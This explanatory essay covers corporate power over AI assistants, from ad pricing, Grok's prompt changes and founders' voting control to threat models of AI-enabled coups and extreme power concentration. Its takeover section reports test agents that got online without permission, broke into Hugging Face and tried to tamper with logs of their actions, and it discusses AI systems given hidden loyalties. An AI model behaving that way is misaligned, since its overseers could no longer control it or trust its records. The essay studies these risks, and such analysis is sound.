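Everyone on a plan with fewer ads or none ends up worse off than they would be if the company sold only subscriptions. It is easy to see why ads bother the people who see them, but the effect on people who pay to avoid them is less obvious. Suppose a keen user values the ad-free plan at $30 a month and a middle plan at $15, and the middle plan costs $10. The user would be $5 better off with the middle plan, so the company can charge at most $25 for the ad-free one:

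$30 − ($15 − $10) = $25

Now the company adds ads to the middle plan. The keen user values it at only $12, and its price falls to $8. The middle plan now leaves the keen user only $4 better off, so the company can charge more for an ad-free service that has not changed:

$30 − ($12 − $8) = $26

Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on ads can be best for consumers as a whole. A complete ban might not help consumers, because it would take away the money that pays for the free service. Ji and colleagues also predict that cheaper computing could lead the company to show fewer ads and still earn more from them, because each ad would accompany a better answer.

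These are predictions from a theory, and Ji and colleagues did not measure what happened to ChatGPT's users or prices. The predictions depend heavily on the assumption of a monopoly, because if OpenAI made its middle plan worse to charge more for the top one, users could switch to Claude, Gemini or a service that runs Kimi. The model is a better guide to what might happen if users become locked in to one assistant. It also assumes that better answers make ads more valuable, which seems likely but which nobody has measured well.

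In the model, biased answers matter mainly because they lower quality. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but users have little way to check this. An owner may also have reasons other than money to change what an assistant tells people.

### How xAI changed Grok's answers

The clearest examples come from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X also uses Grok to label posts in its feed. A developer gives a chatbot standing instructions, called a system prompt, that it receives before each user's question. Changing a sentence in the prompt can alter millions of answers within minutes, while training a new model takes months.

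In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without permission, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt, promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's prompts.

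Two months later, in early July, xAI deliberately changed Grok's instructions. Musk had complained that Grok repeated the views of the mainstream media. The company told Grok to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness and apologised. It blamed a separate update, live for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions and made Grok copy the tone of extremist posts. Musk presumably did not want this result, which suggests that owners can change a chatbot's politics much more easily than they can predict the consequences.

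For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), The New York Times put 41 political questions to versions of Grok with different prompts. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates.

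Other developers also decide how their chatbots handle politics, and a model with no instructions would still reflect its training. Musk can argue that he was correcting a bias he had not chosen. Grok's users learned about several of the changes quickly, partly because xAI published its prompts. But users had no say in the changes, and publishing a prompt does not disclose what a developer did during training.

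### Do chatbots change people's minds?

Fisher and colleagues, in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), tested something close to what xAI did. They gave a chatbot hidden instructions to lean left, lean right or stay neutral, then had about 300 Americans use it while forming opinions on little-known political topics and dividing up a city's budget. People tended to shift towards the chatbot's bias after a few exchanges, even if they supported the other party. Participants had little reason to hold firm views on most of these topics, so the experiment is better evidence about new issues than about familiar ones.

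Before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans discuss the candidates with a chatbot that argued for one of them (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). On a scale from 0 to 100, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The American effects are small, but larger than researchers have usually found for television ads.

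A developer can also make a chatbot more persuasive. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive chatbots filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The training also worked on small open-weight models, so persuasive chatbots can be built without the leading developers.

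In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk about politics with a chatbot that was arguing for something or had a hidden lean. Most people use assistants for other things, and someone who notices a slant can switch to a different assistant. But the leading developers can reach people more easily than a campaign can, because a campaign has to persuade voters to start a conversation, while voters already bring questions to a popular assistant.

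Outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and compare the answers, as The New York Times did. This is easier than reconstructing millions of personal feeds. The test works less well on an agent that remembers its user. Such an agent may give a journalist with a new account a different answer from the one it gives someone whose emails it has read for a year, and that person has no other answer to compare theirs with.

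## Who can overrule the people who run these firms?

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, and its shareholders elect the directors. But at several large technology firms the founders hold more votes than all the other shareholders combined, so they can vote out the directors who supervise them. Employees can refuse to do the work, and governments can pass laws, cancel contracts or go to court. A journalist who catches a chatbot slanting its answers can embarrass its owner but cannot order a correction.

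### How ten votes a share turn a small stake into a majority

Companies usually give each share one vote. A company with dual-class shares sells ordinary shares to the public and gives its founders shares with extra votes, often ten each. Suppose a founder owns 12 of a company's 100 shares. With one vote a share, the founder has 12% of the votes. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each, the founder has 120 votes and everyone else has 88:

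120 ÷ (120 + 88) ≈ 58%

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder who owns a fraction f of the shares has a majority of the votes when 10f is greater than 1 − f. This means f must exceed 1/11, or about 9%. A company can lower this threshold by issuing shares with no votes, as Alphabet has done. If half of all the shares had no votes, a founder could control the company with less than 5% of its shares.

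Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares but holds over 60% of the votes (Michelotti, 2025, *Concentration of Power in the Broligarch Era*). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have kept over 50% of Alphabet's votes while Sundar Pichai runs the company. When Michelotti wrote, Elon Musk had near-total control of X, which was then a private company. X now belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 with extra votes for Musk.

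Zuckerberg would win a Meta shareholder vote even if every other shareholder voted against him. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Listening to those shareholders might have helped users too.

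Apple and Amazon give every share one vote, so their shareholders could remove a chief executive. Jeff Bezos owned about 11% of Amazon in 2025 and had the same share of the votes. But shareholders mostly want profits, and equal voting does little for anyone else. Amazon had equal voting throughout the years when it closed German sellers' accounts without explanation.

Defenders of unequal votes say that nobody has to buy the shares, and that founders who can't be sacked are free to make slow, risky investments. Figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), give this some support. Among technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980, those with dual-class shares did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks in the three years after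 listing, while those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. Unequal votes may not have caused the difference, because investors accept such terms most readily from founders whose companies already look promising. The figures also measure shareholders' returns, which can be high even when a company treats its users badly.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion the following month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares.

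| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on most other matters, including the other three directors | No |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
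| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The founders' Class F share protects their control better than ten-vote shares would, because it carries 50.1% of the vote however little of the company they own. A founder with ten-vote shares loses control after selling too many of them. The Class F founders hold about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company, and could give away nearly all of them without losing control.

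Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic goes public* that this could happen in five years or thirty.

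The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to choose directors is separate from the founders' 50.1%. Suppose Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe. The trustees could not forbid the release, because the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). But they could replace the four directors they choose, and the founders could not use the Class F share to stop them from filling those seats. The four new directors could then outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei.

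In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the company's trust if they act together. If he is right, the trustees could prevail in a serious dispute only if enough employees did not side with the founders. Public shareholders would have little say either way.

An empty seat can also weaken the trust. In early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats on the board, and it had not appointed the other three directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive could break a tie under the company's rules at the time. In practice, the trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to.

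The trustees' backgrounds matter because their main power is to judge other people. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes it as a group of experts in AI and ethics. By October 2026 the four serving trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety. But trustees who lack technical knowledge can hire advisers, while a lack of independence or of experience standing up to powerful people is harder to fix.

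### OpenAI's board and its employees

The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the board took Altman back. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him soon left the board. By Weber's definition, the board lacked power over Altman because it could not carry out its will when others resisted.

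OpenAI became a public benefit corporation when it reorganised in October 2025. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors, and the foundation's safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. This gives the foundation more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which chooses only a majority of the board. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who could overrule the company also help run it.

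Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023. He and Idan Reiter argue that boards created to protect a mission can end up damaging it. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's (Gioino 2026, *Harvard Law*). When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could override Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and in 2022 it gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell there. Unilever later separated from its ice cream business.

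Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement because a large majority of its investors could abolish the trust, and he expected this to keep the trustees cautious. He said this in June 2026, before Anthropic published the terms of the founders' share. He also based his argument on only three companies, including an ice cream maker. OpenAI's experience does suggest that a board needs support from employees as well as legal rights, so it is important to know what employees will support.

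### What employees can and cannot stop

One resignation does little harm to a large company, but hundreds of employees who leave together can cripple it. Users who want to leave a platform face a similar problem of having to act together, though colleagues can organise more easily than millions of strangers. At OpenAI in 2023, employees had an offer of jobs elsewhere and a shared financial interest, since many owned stakes that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. They used their power to restore a chief executive, so powerful employees don't necessarily restrain the person at the top.

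In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that commitment in February 2025.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. By addressing the government, they avoided asking any one company to slow down while its rivals went ahead. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. The letter may have influenced them, but all four had spoken about the dangers of AI for years.

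Employees who act alone or in small groups are in a weaker position. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, and that talking to METR was his job.

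OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that handles valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them, and a researcher may break such a rule while trying to report a danger. OpenAI made the rules, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty, much as a platform does when it suspends an account. The public cannot judge whether the penalty was fair without seeing what the researchers shared. Whether or not it was fair, their colleagues may become more careful about talking to outside evaluators after seeing three people lose their jobs in a dispute over doing so.

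### What the firms spend on politics

Governments have powers that no employee or shareholder has, but technology firms spend money to influence how governments use those powers. Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, a record for the company. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. These sums are tiny for the largest firms. Meta's revenue in 2024 averaged more than $26 million every hour and a half.

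They have spent far more on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, raised $125 million in 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future favours light national rules for AI over separate state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. By February 2026 Meta had also set aside $65 million for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

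These early totals leave out the last months before the November midterms. AI companies and investors have funded opposing sides, though by very unequal amounts. Voters can also reject expensive campaigns. Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2025, and their candidate lost by about ten percentage points.

Musk and Donald Trump have each had influence over the other. Musk spent over $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and then led a White House effort to shrink federal agencies, some of which regulated his companies. When they quarrelled in June 2025, Trump threatened to end the government contracts of Musk's companies. A business that sells rockets to the government can gain or lose a great deal depending on its relationship with the president.

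### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage military systems. The label goes further than switching to another supplier, because it restricts how defence contractors use the company's products, and the company can lose other customers as a result.

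The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

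The government has a serious argument, since the president who commands the armed forces is elected and Anthropic's leaders are not. An army that relied on Claude would not want Anthropic to change or withdraw the model during a war, and Musk's refusal to extend Starlink's coverage near Crimea shows that this fear is realistic.

Every developer that updates its own models can influence them, so the appeals court's reasoning could apply to most of the industry. The Pentagon used the label against a company that had asked for limits, and the California court found retaliation, so this was probably not a coincidence. Anthropic could take its case to independent judges, and one court ruled for it. Even so, the dispute gives other developers a reason to hesitate before refusing a military use, even one they believe is wrong.

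In this case, the government used its power to remove limits on surveillance and weapons. People who fear powerful technology firms might welcome a government that can overrule those firms, but here Americans worried about surveillance would have been relying on a private company's terms of service to protect them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to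 Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Outside auditors could discover problems that a company's managers had missed or ignored. Companies hire their own financial auditors too, but the law requires those audits and punishes executives who certify false accounts. The accord creates no comparable penalty. It also requires companies to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may begin without an agreed definition of what is adequate.

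A company that ignored the accord would still risk annoying an administration that awards large contracts and had fought one of the signatories in court. That risk could make the commitments stronger than the word "voluntary" suggests, but it could also make enforcement unpredictable, since officials might press hard on a company they disliked and overlook the same failure at another.

### Dario Amodei on concentrated power

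Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has criticised the concentration of power that his own company is part of. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that AI could create personal fortunes in the trillions and give their owners too much political influence. In a podcast interview the next month, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

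Critics suspect that such warnings serve Anthropic. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading AI developers and let the government block dangerous training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The term describes an industry shaping regulation to suit itself, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Amodei had already rejected the general charge in February, saying "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest".

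That is too simple, because a reputation for caution can attract customers and researchers. But some of Anthropic's choices have been expensive. It kept its limits on military use, though dropping them would probably have avoided its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, yet on 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Even a self-interested company might support a good law, so Sacks's charge doesn't settle whether Amodei's proposals would make AI safer.

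The founders' pledge to give away money is a weaker answer to worries about power. It would reduce their fortunes and so the amount they could spend on politics, but it would not reduce their votes, because the Class F share would keep its 50.1%. Anthropic's defenders can point out that Amodei needs three other founders to agree before he can use that share, whereas Zuckerberg needs nobody's agreement at Meta. But the seven founders have worked together since they left OpenAI, and people who share a mission and a history may seldom vote against one another.

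## Could advanced AI make a firm's power impossible to contest?

Even a founder whom nobody can outvote depends on employees who could leave, customers who could stop paying and governments that could enforce the law. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could free a company's leaders from depending on any of them. The result would be extreme power concentration, which Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* breaks into three parts: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire great power, they use it to disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

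No company today is close to having power that no one can contest. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP. The worry is what a company could do with AI systems much more capable than today's.

### The argument in four premises

The case for taking the danger seriously runs roughly as follows.

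1. AI systems will be able to do most of the work that powerful people now need others to do for them.
2. A few people will control AI systems far more capable than anyone else's.
3. Those people could use the systems to take important decisions out of everyone else's hands.
4. Nobody could later take that power back.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make this point about AI catastrophes in general, warning that support for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. Doubts also accumulate. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion a chance of about 24%:

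0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

If each premise has a 50% probability, the probability of the outcome is about 6%. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show how people can find every step plausible and still think the outcome unlikely, and why they may want to prevent it anyway.

### Why rulers and executives need other people

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run its business, according to 80,000 Hours. Those people have to believe their work is good, or at least acceptable. If enough of them object, they can strike, resign or tell a journalist.

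People near the top matter even more, because heads of state rely on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might join a coup, and chief executives rely on boards and senior managers. Stead and Hobbs think AI could weaken these coalitions by letting a leader give orders directly to loyal machines. OpenAI's employees forced Sam Altman's return in 2023 by threatening to leave, but a company whose AI systems did most of the work could let its employees leave.

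AI already does much of the work at the companies that build it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. With only high-level human supervision, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% by August.

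Software research is unusually easy to automate, because it happens on computers and has many clear measures of success. Progress there does not show that AI could soon run a warehouse or a police force. In a survey of leading AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the typical forecast was a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but the same chance for all human occupations only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests the researchers had no settled view.

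However, a group seeking power would mainly need to automate the work of people whose refusal could stop it, such as soldiers, engineers and administrators. It could still depend on farmers and nurses, who would find it harder to bring down a government that no longer needed human soldiers.

The AI replacements would also have to obey. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its AI agents separate tests of their hacking skills. The agents communicated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI model host Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Chan and colleagues cite this as evidence that people could lose control of AI. It also gives anyone planning to seize power with an AI workforce a reason to hesitate, since the workforce might turn on them.

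### Can one developer pull far ahead?

According to *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have all been within a few months of each other, and open-weight models are not far behind. As long as this continues, a company that tried to overpower everyone else would face rivals with nearly the same tools.

People who expect a larger gap usually think that AI will speed up AI research, because better systems would do more of the research and produce still better systems. Chan and colleagues call a dramatic acceleration of this kind an intelligence explosion. They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands.

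The acceleration would have to overcome the tendency of discoveries to become harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. The balance depends on a number called r, the returns to research effort. In a simplified version, each doubling of the total research done so far makes the AI workforce 2ʳ times as productive. Each doubling also requires twice as much work as the one before, so its length compared with the previous one is

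2 ÷ 2ʳ

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. If r is 1.5, the workforce becomes 2.8 times as productive and the next doubling takes 71% as long. If r is 0.8, the next doubling takes 15% longer.

Ho and Whitfill's analysis of past AI progress, which Chan and colleagues use, gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in this range after AI took over all the research, and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

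Several things could prevent an explosion in AI capabilities. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and some tasks may remain hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and say that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion. Chan's co-authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work well but also benefit if investors believe that their systems could transform the world.

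Faster AI progress would make a company's lead more valuable, even if its rivals sped up too. If a rival stayed three months behind while both companies progressed ten times faster, the gap between them would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. Their systems would be about as far apart as the best models of mid-2024 and those of late 2026.

That advantage would last only while progress stayed fast. If the leader reached a limit, the rival would reach it three months later. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those three months to do something the rival could not undo. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes an extreme case in *AGI and World Government*. In this case, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work as well as a person, could decide what happens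 next for the whole world. Forethought calls this speculative and says it depends on how fast and how concentrated progress is.

A developer that pulled ahead would still need chips and data centres. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from these companies, which could cut off a developer that seemed dangerous. Google would be harder to stop this way because it has its own models, chip designs and data centres, but it still depends on TSMC to make its chips.

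### From a lead to control

A small group with far better AI than everyone else might seize control of institutions, become too rich for governments to control, or interfere with the public's understanding of what was happening. 80,000 Hours found that experts disagree about which of these risks matters most, and it worries mainly about combinations of them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought studied the seizure of governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) and identified three dangers. Officials could make AI systems loyal to a leader rather than to the law, someone could give AI systems hidden loyalties, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

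An AI system with a hidden loyalty would seem to work as intended while secretly serving a person or group. If AI systems helped to train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, eventually to the systems that run an army. A crude comparison is xAI's Grok, whose prompt included an instruction to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk. Users soon discovered the instruction because they could get Grok to reveal the prompt. They couldn't find a loyalty that came from training this way, because it wouldn't be written in the prompt. But xAI's later changes made Grok praise Hitler, which suggests that giving a model a precise and lasting loyalty is harder than adding a bias.

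A company could use an army to take over a country only if the army already used the company's AI. This could happen, since Cotra expects every country's military to depend eventually on AI for protection against other countries' AI. A small force might then be enough, because a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it. But mature democracies almost never have coups, and an army that bought AI from several suppliers would be harder to control through any one of them.

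Growing rich enough to ignore governments would take longer. Suppose a company earns 1% of the world's income and its income grows by 50% a year, while everyone else's grows by 3%. It would earn half of the world's income after about 12 years. During that time, governments could tax it, regulate it or break it up, and rivals could copy it and push down its prices. At present, competition is so intense that even OpenAI is spending more cash than it takes in.

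A more realistic economic danger is that governments come to depend on AI companies. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours that involves no lawbreaking or violence, AI companies provide most of the US government's tax revenue by 2032. A president who wants to block a merger between two of them gives up after economic models run on one company's AI predict disaster.

In that scenario, AI assistants also interfere with public understanding by giving citizens who ask about the merger persuasive arguments in its favour. Companies could also keep their best systems secret, or use AI to lobby every member of Congress individually. The experiments with persuasive chatbots give some support to this fear. The effects so far are modest, and people in the real world would hear other arguments too, but nobody knows how much more persuasive AI can become.

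### Could people take the power back?

Dictators have lost power because soldiers refused orders, workers went on strike, foreign armies invaded or the dictator died. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken all of these checks, as does 80,000 Hours. Automated forces might obey any order, and strikes have no effect if nobody needs the strikers' work. A country with a lasting lead in AI would have less to fear from foreign armies. AI systems could keep applying a leader's values after the leader dies.

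This is the most speculative part of the argument, because nobody has ever run a state this way. The people in charge would have to keep their systems secure and under their control through decades of upgrades, and they might fall out with one another. Chips wear out, and making new ones currently takes specialised suppliers in several countries. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that giving AI a great deal of authority does not by itself mean losing that authority permanently, since people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace a system and institutions that can change the arrangement.

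But a regime can be terrible without being permanent. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. If AI made such a government last even twice as long, that would be reason enough to worry.

80,000 Hours considers whether concentrated power could turn out well. AI might create so much wealth that everyone would live comfortably, and leaders who felt completely secure would have less reason to persecute opponents. But people willing to seize power are unlikely to be the kindest, and those who began with good intentions would face no consequences for abandoning them.

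### How far the platform record supports the argument

Platforms offer evidence for parts of the argument. Some students stayed on TikTok though they wished it did not exist, and X can change what millions of people see without their noticing. Musk, by his own account, refused Ukraine's request for Starlink coverage during an attack. In each case, people depended on a company and had no practical way to overrule it.

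All of these companies still depend on workers, customers and courts. Amazon changed its terms for sellers after one national authority opened proceedings, Meta had to imitate TikTok to hold its users' attention, and Google appealed against the search ruling instead of ignoring it.

A seller whose account Amazon closes may get a poor explanation and a slow appeal, but can still sue or sell elsewhere at a loss. Under extreme power concentration, the seller would have nowhere else to go, and no court could enforce a judgment against those in charge. The platform record therefore supports the claim that companies use their power in their own interest, but gives little support to the claim that a company could put itself beyond the law. The second claim depends on AI replacing the people who now make companies obey the law.

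### Losing power without a conspirator

Most people could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do because people vote, choose what to buy, and do work that the economy and the state need. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Governments educate children partly because they need skilled workers who will pay taxes.

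Suppose an insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI because a competitor has already done so and cut its prices. Other companies do the same, wages fall and governments turn to taxing AI companies' profits. Politicians then have less reason to care whether voters are healthy and educated, and more reason to please the AI companies. Those companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse course. Each decision makes sense to the person making it, and a company that refuses to automate loses business to its competitors.

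Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which depend less on their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue. Norway is a counterexample, since it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found oil, as many countries will be if AI transforms their economies. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, and AI might take over those roles too.

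People might not notice the change at first, because they could be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but no longer steer the economy or the state, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems can use those resources more profitably. In either case, power might pass to AI systems that no human directs. This would not be extreme power concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it, unless a small group ended up in charge.

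Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this story every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have organised against technologies, fought over them and changed how others used them. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of powerful AI to cause upheaval. Some resistance has already begun, including the lawsuits over addictive apps and the open letter from employees of AI companies.

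Kulveit and colleagues foresaw part of this objection. They reply that resistance is hard because pressure in one area spreads to others, and that a country which keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth, unopposed decline much less likely, but it does not show that resistance would succeed.

### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 dangers of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts estimated the chance that each danger would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030, first if companies and governments carried on as usual and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The average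 estimates for four of the dangers were as follows.

| Danger | Carrying on as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

When asked which three dangers concerned them most, 23.5% of the experts included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks came higher, with 26.8%.

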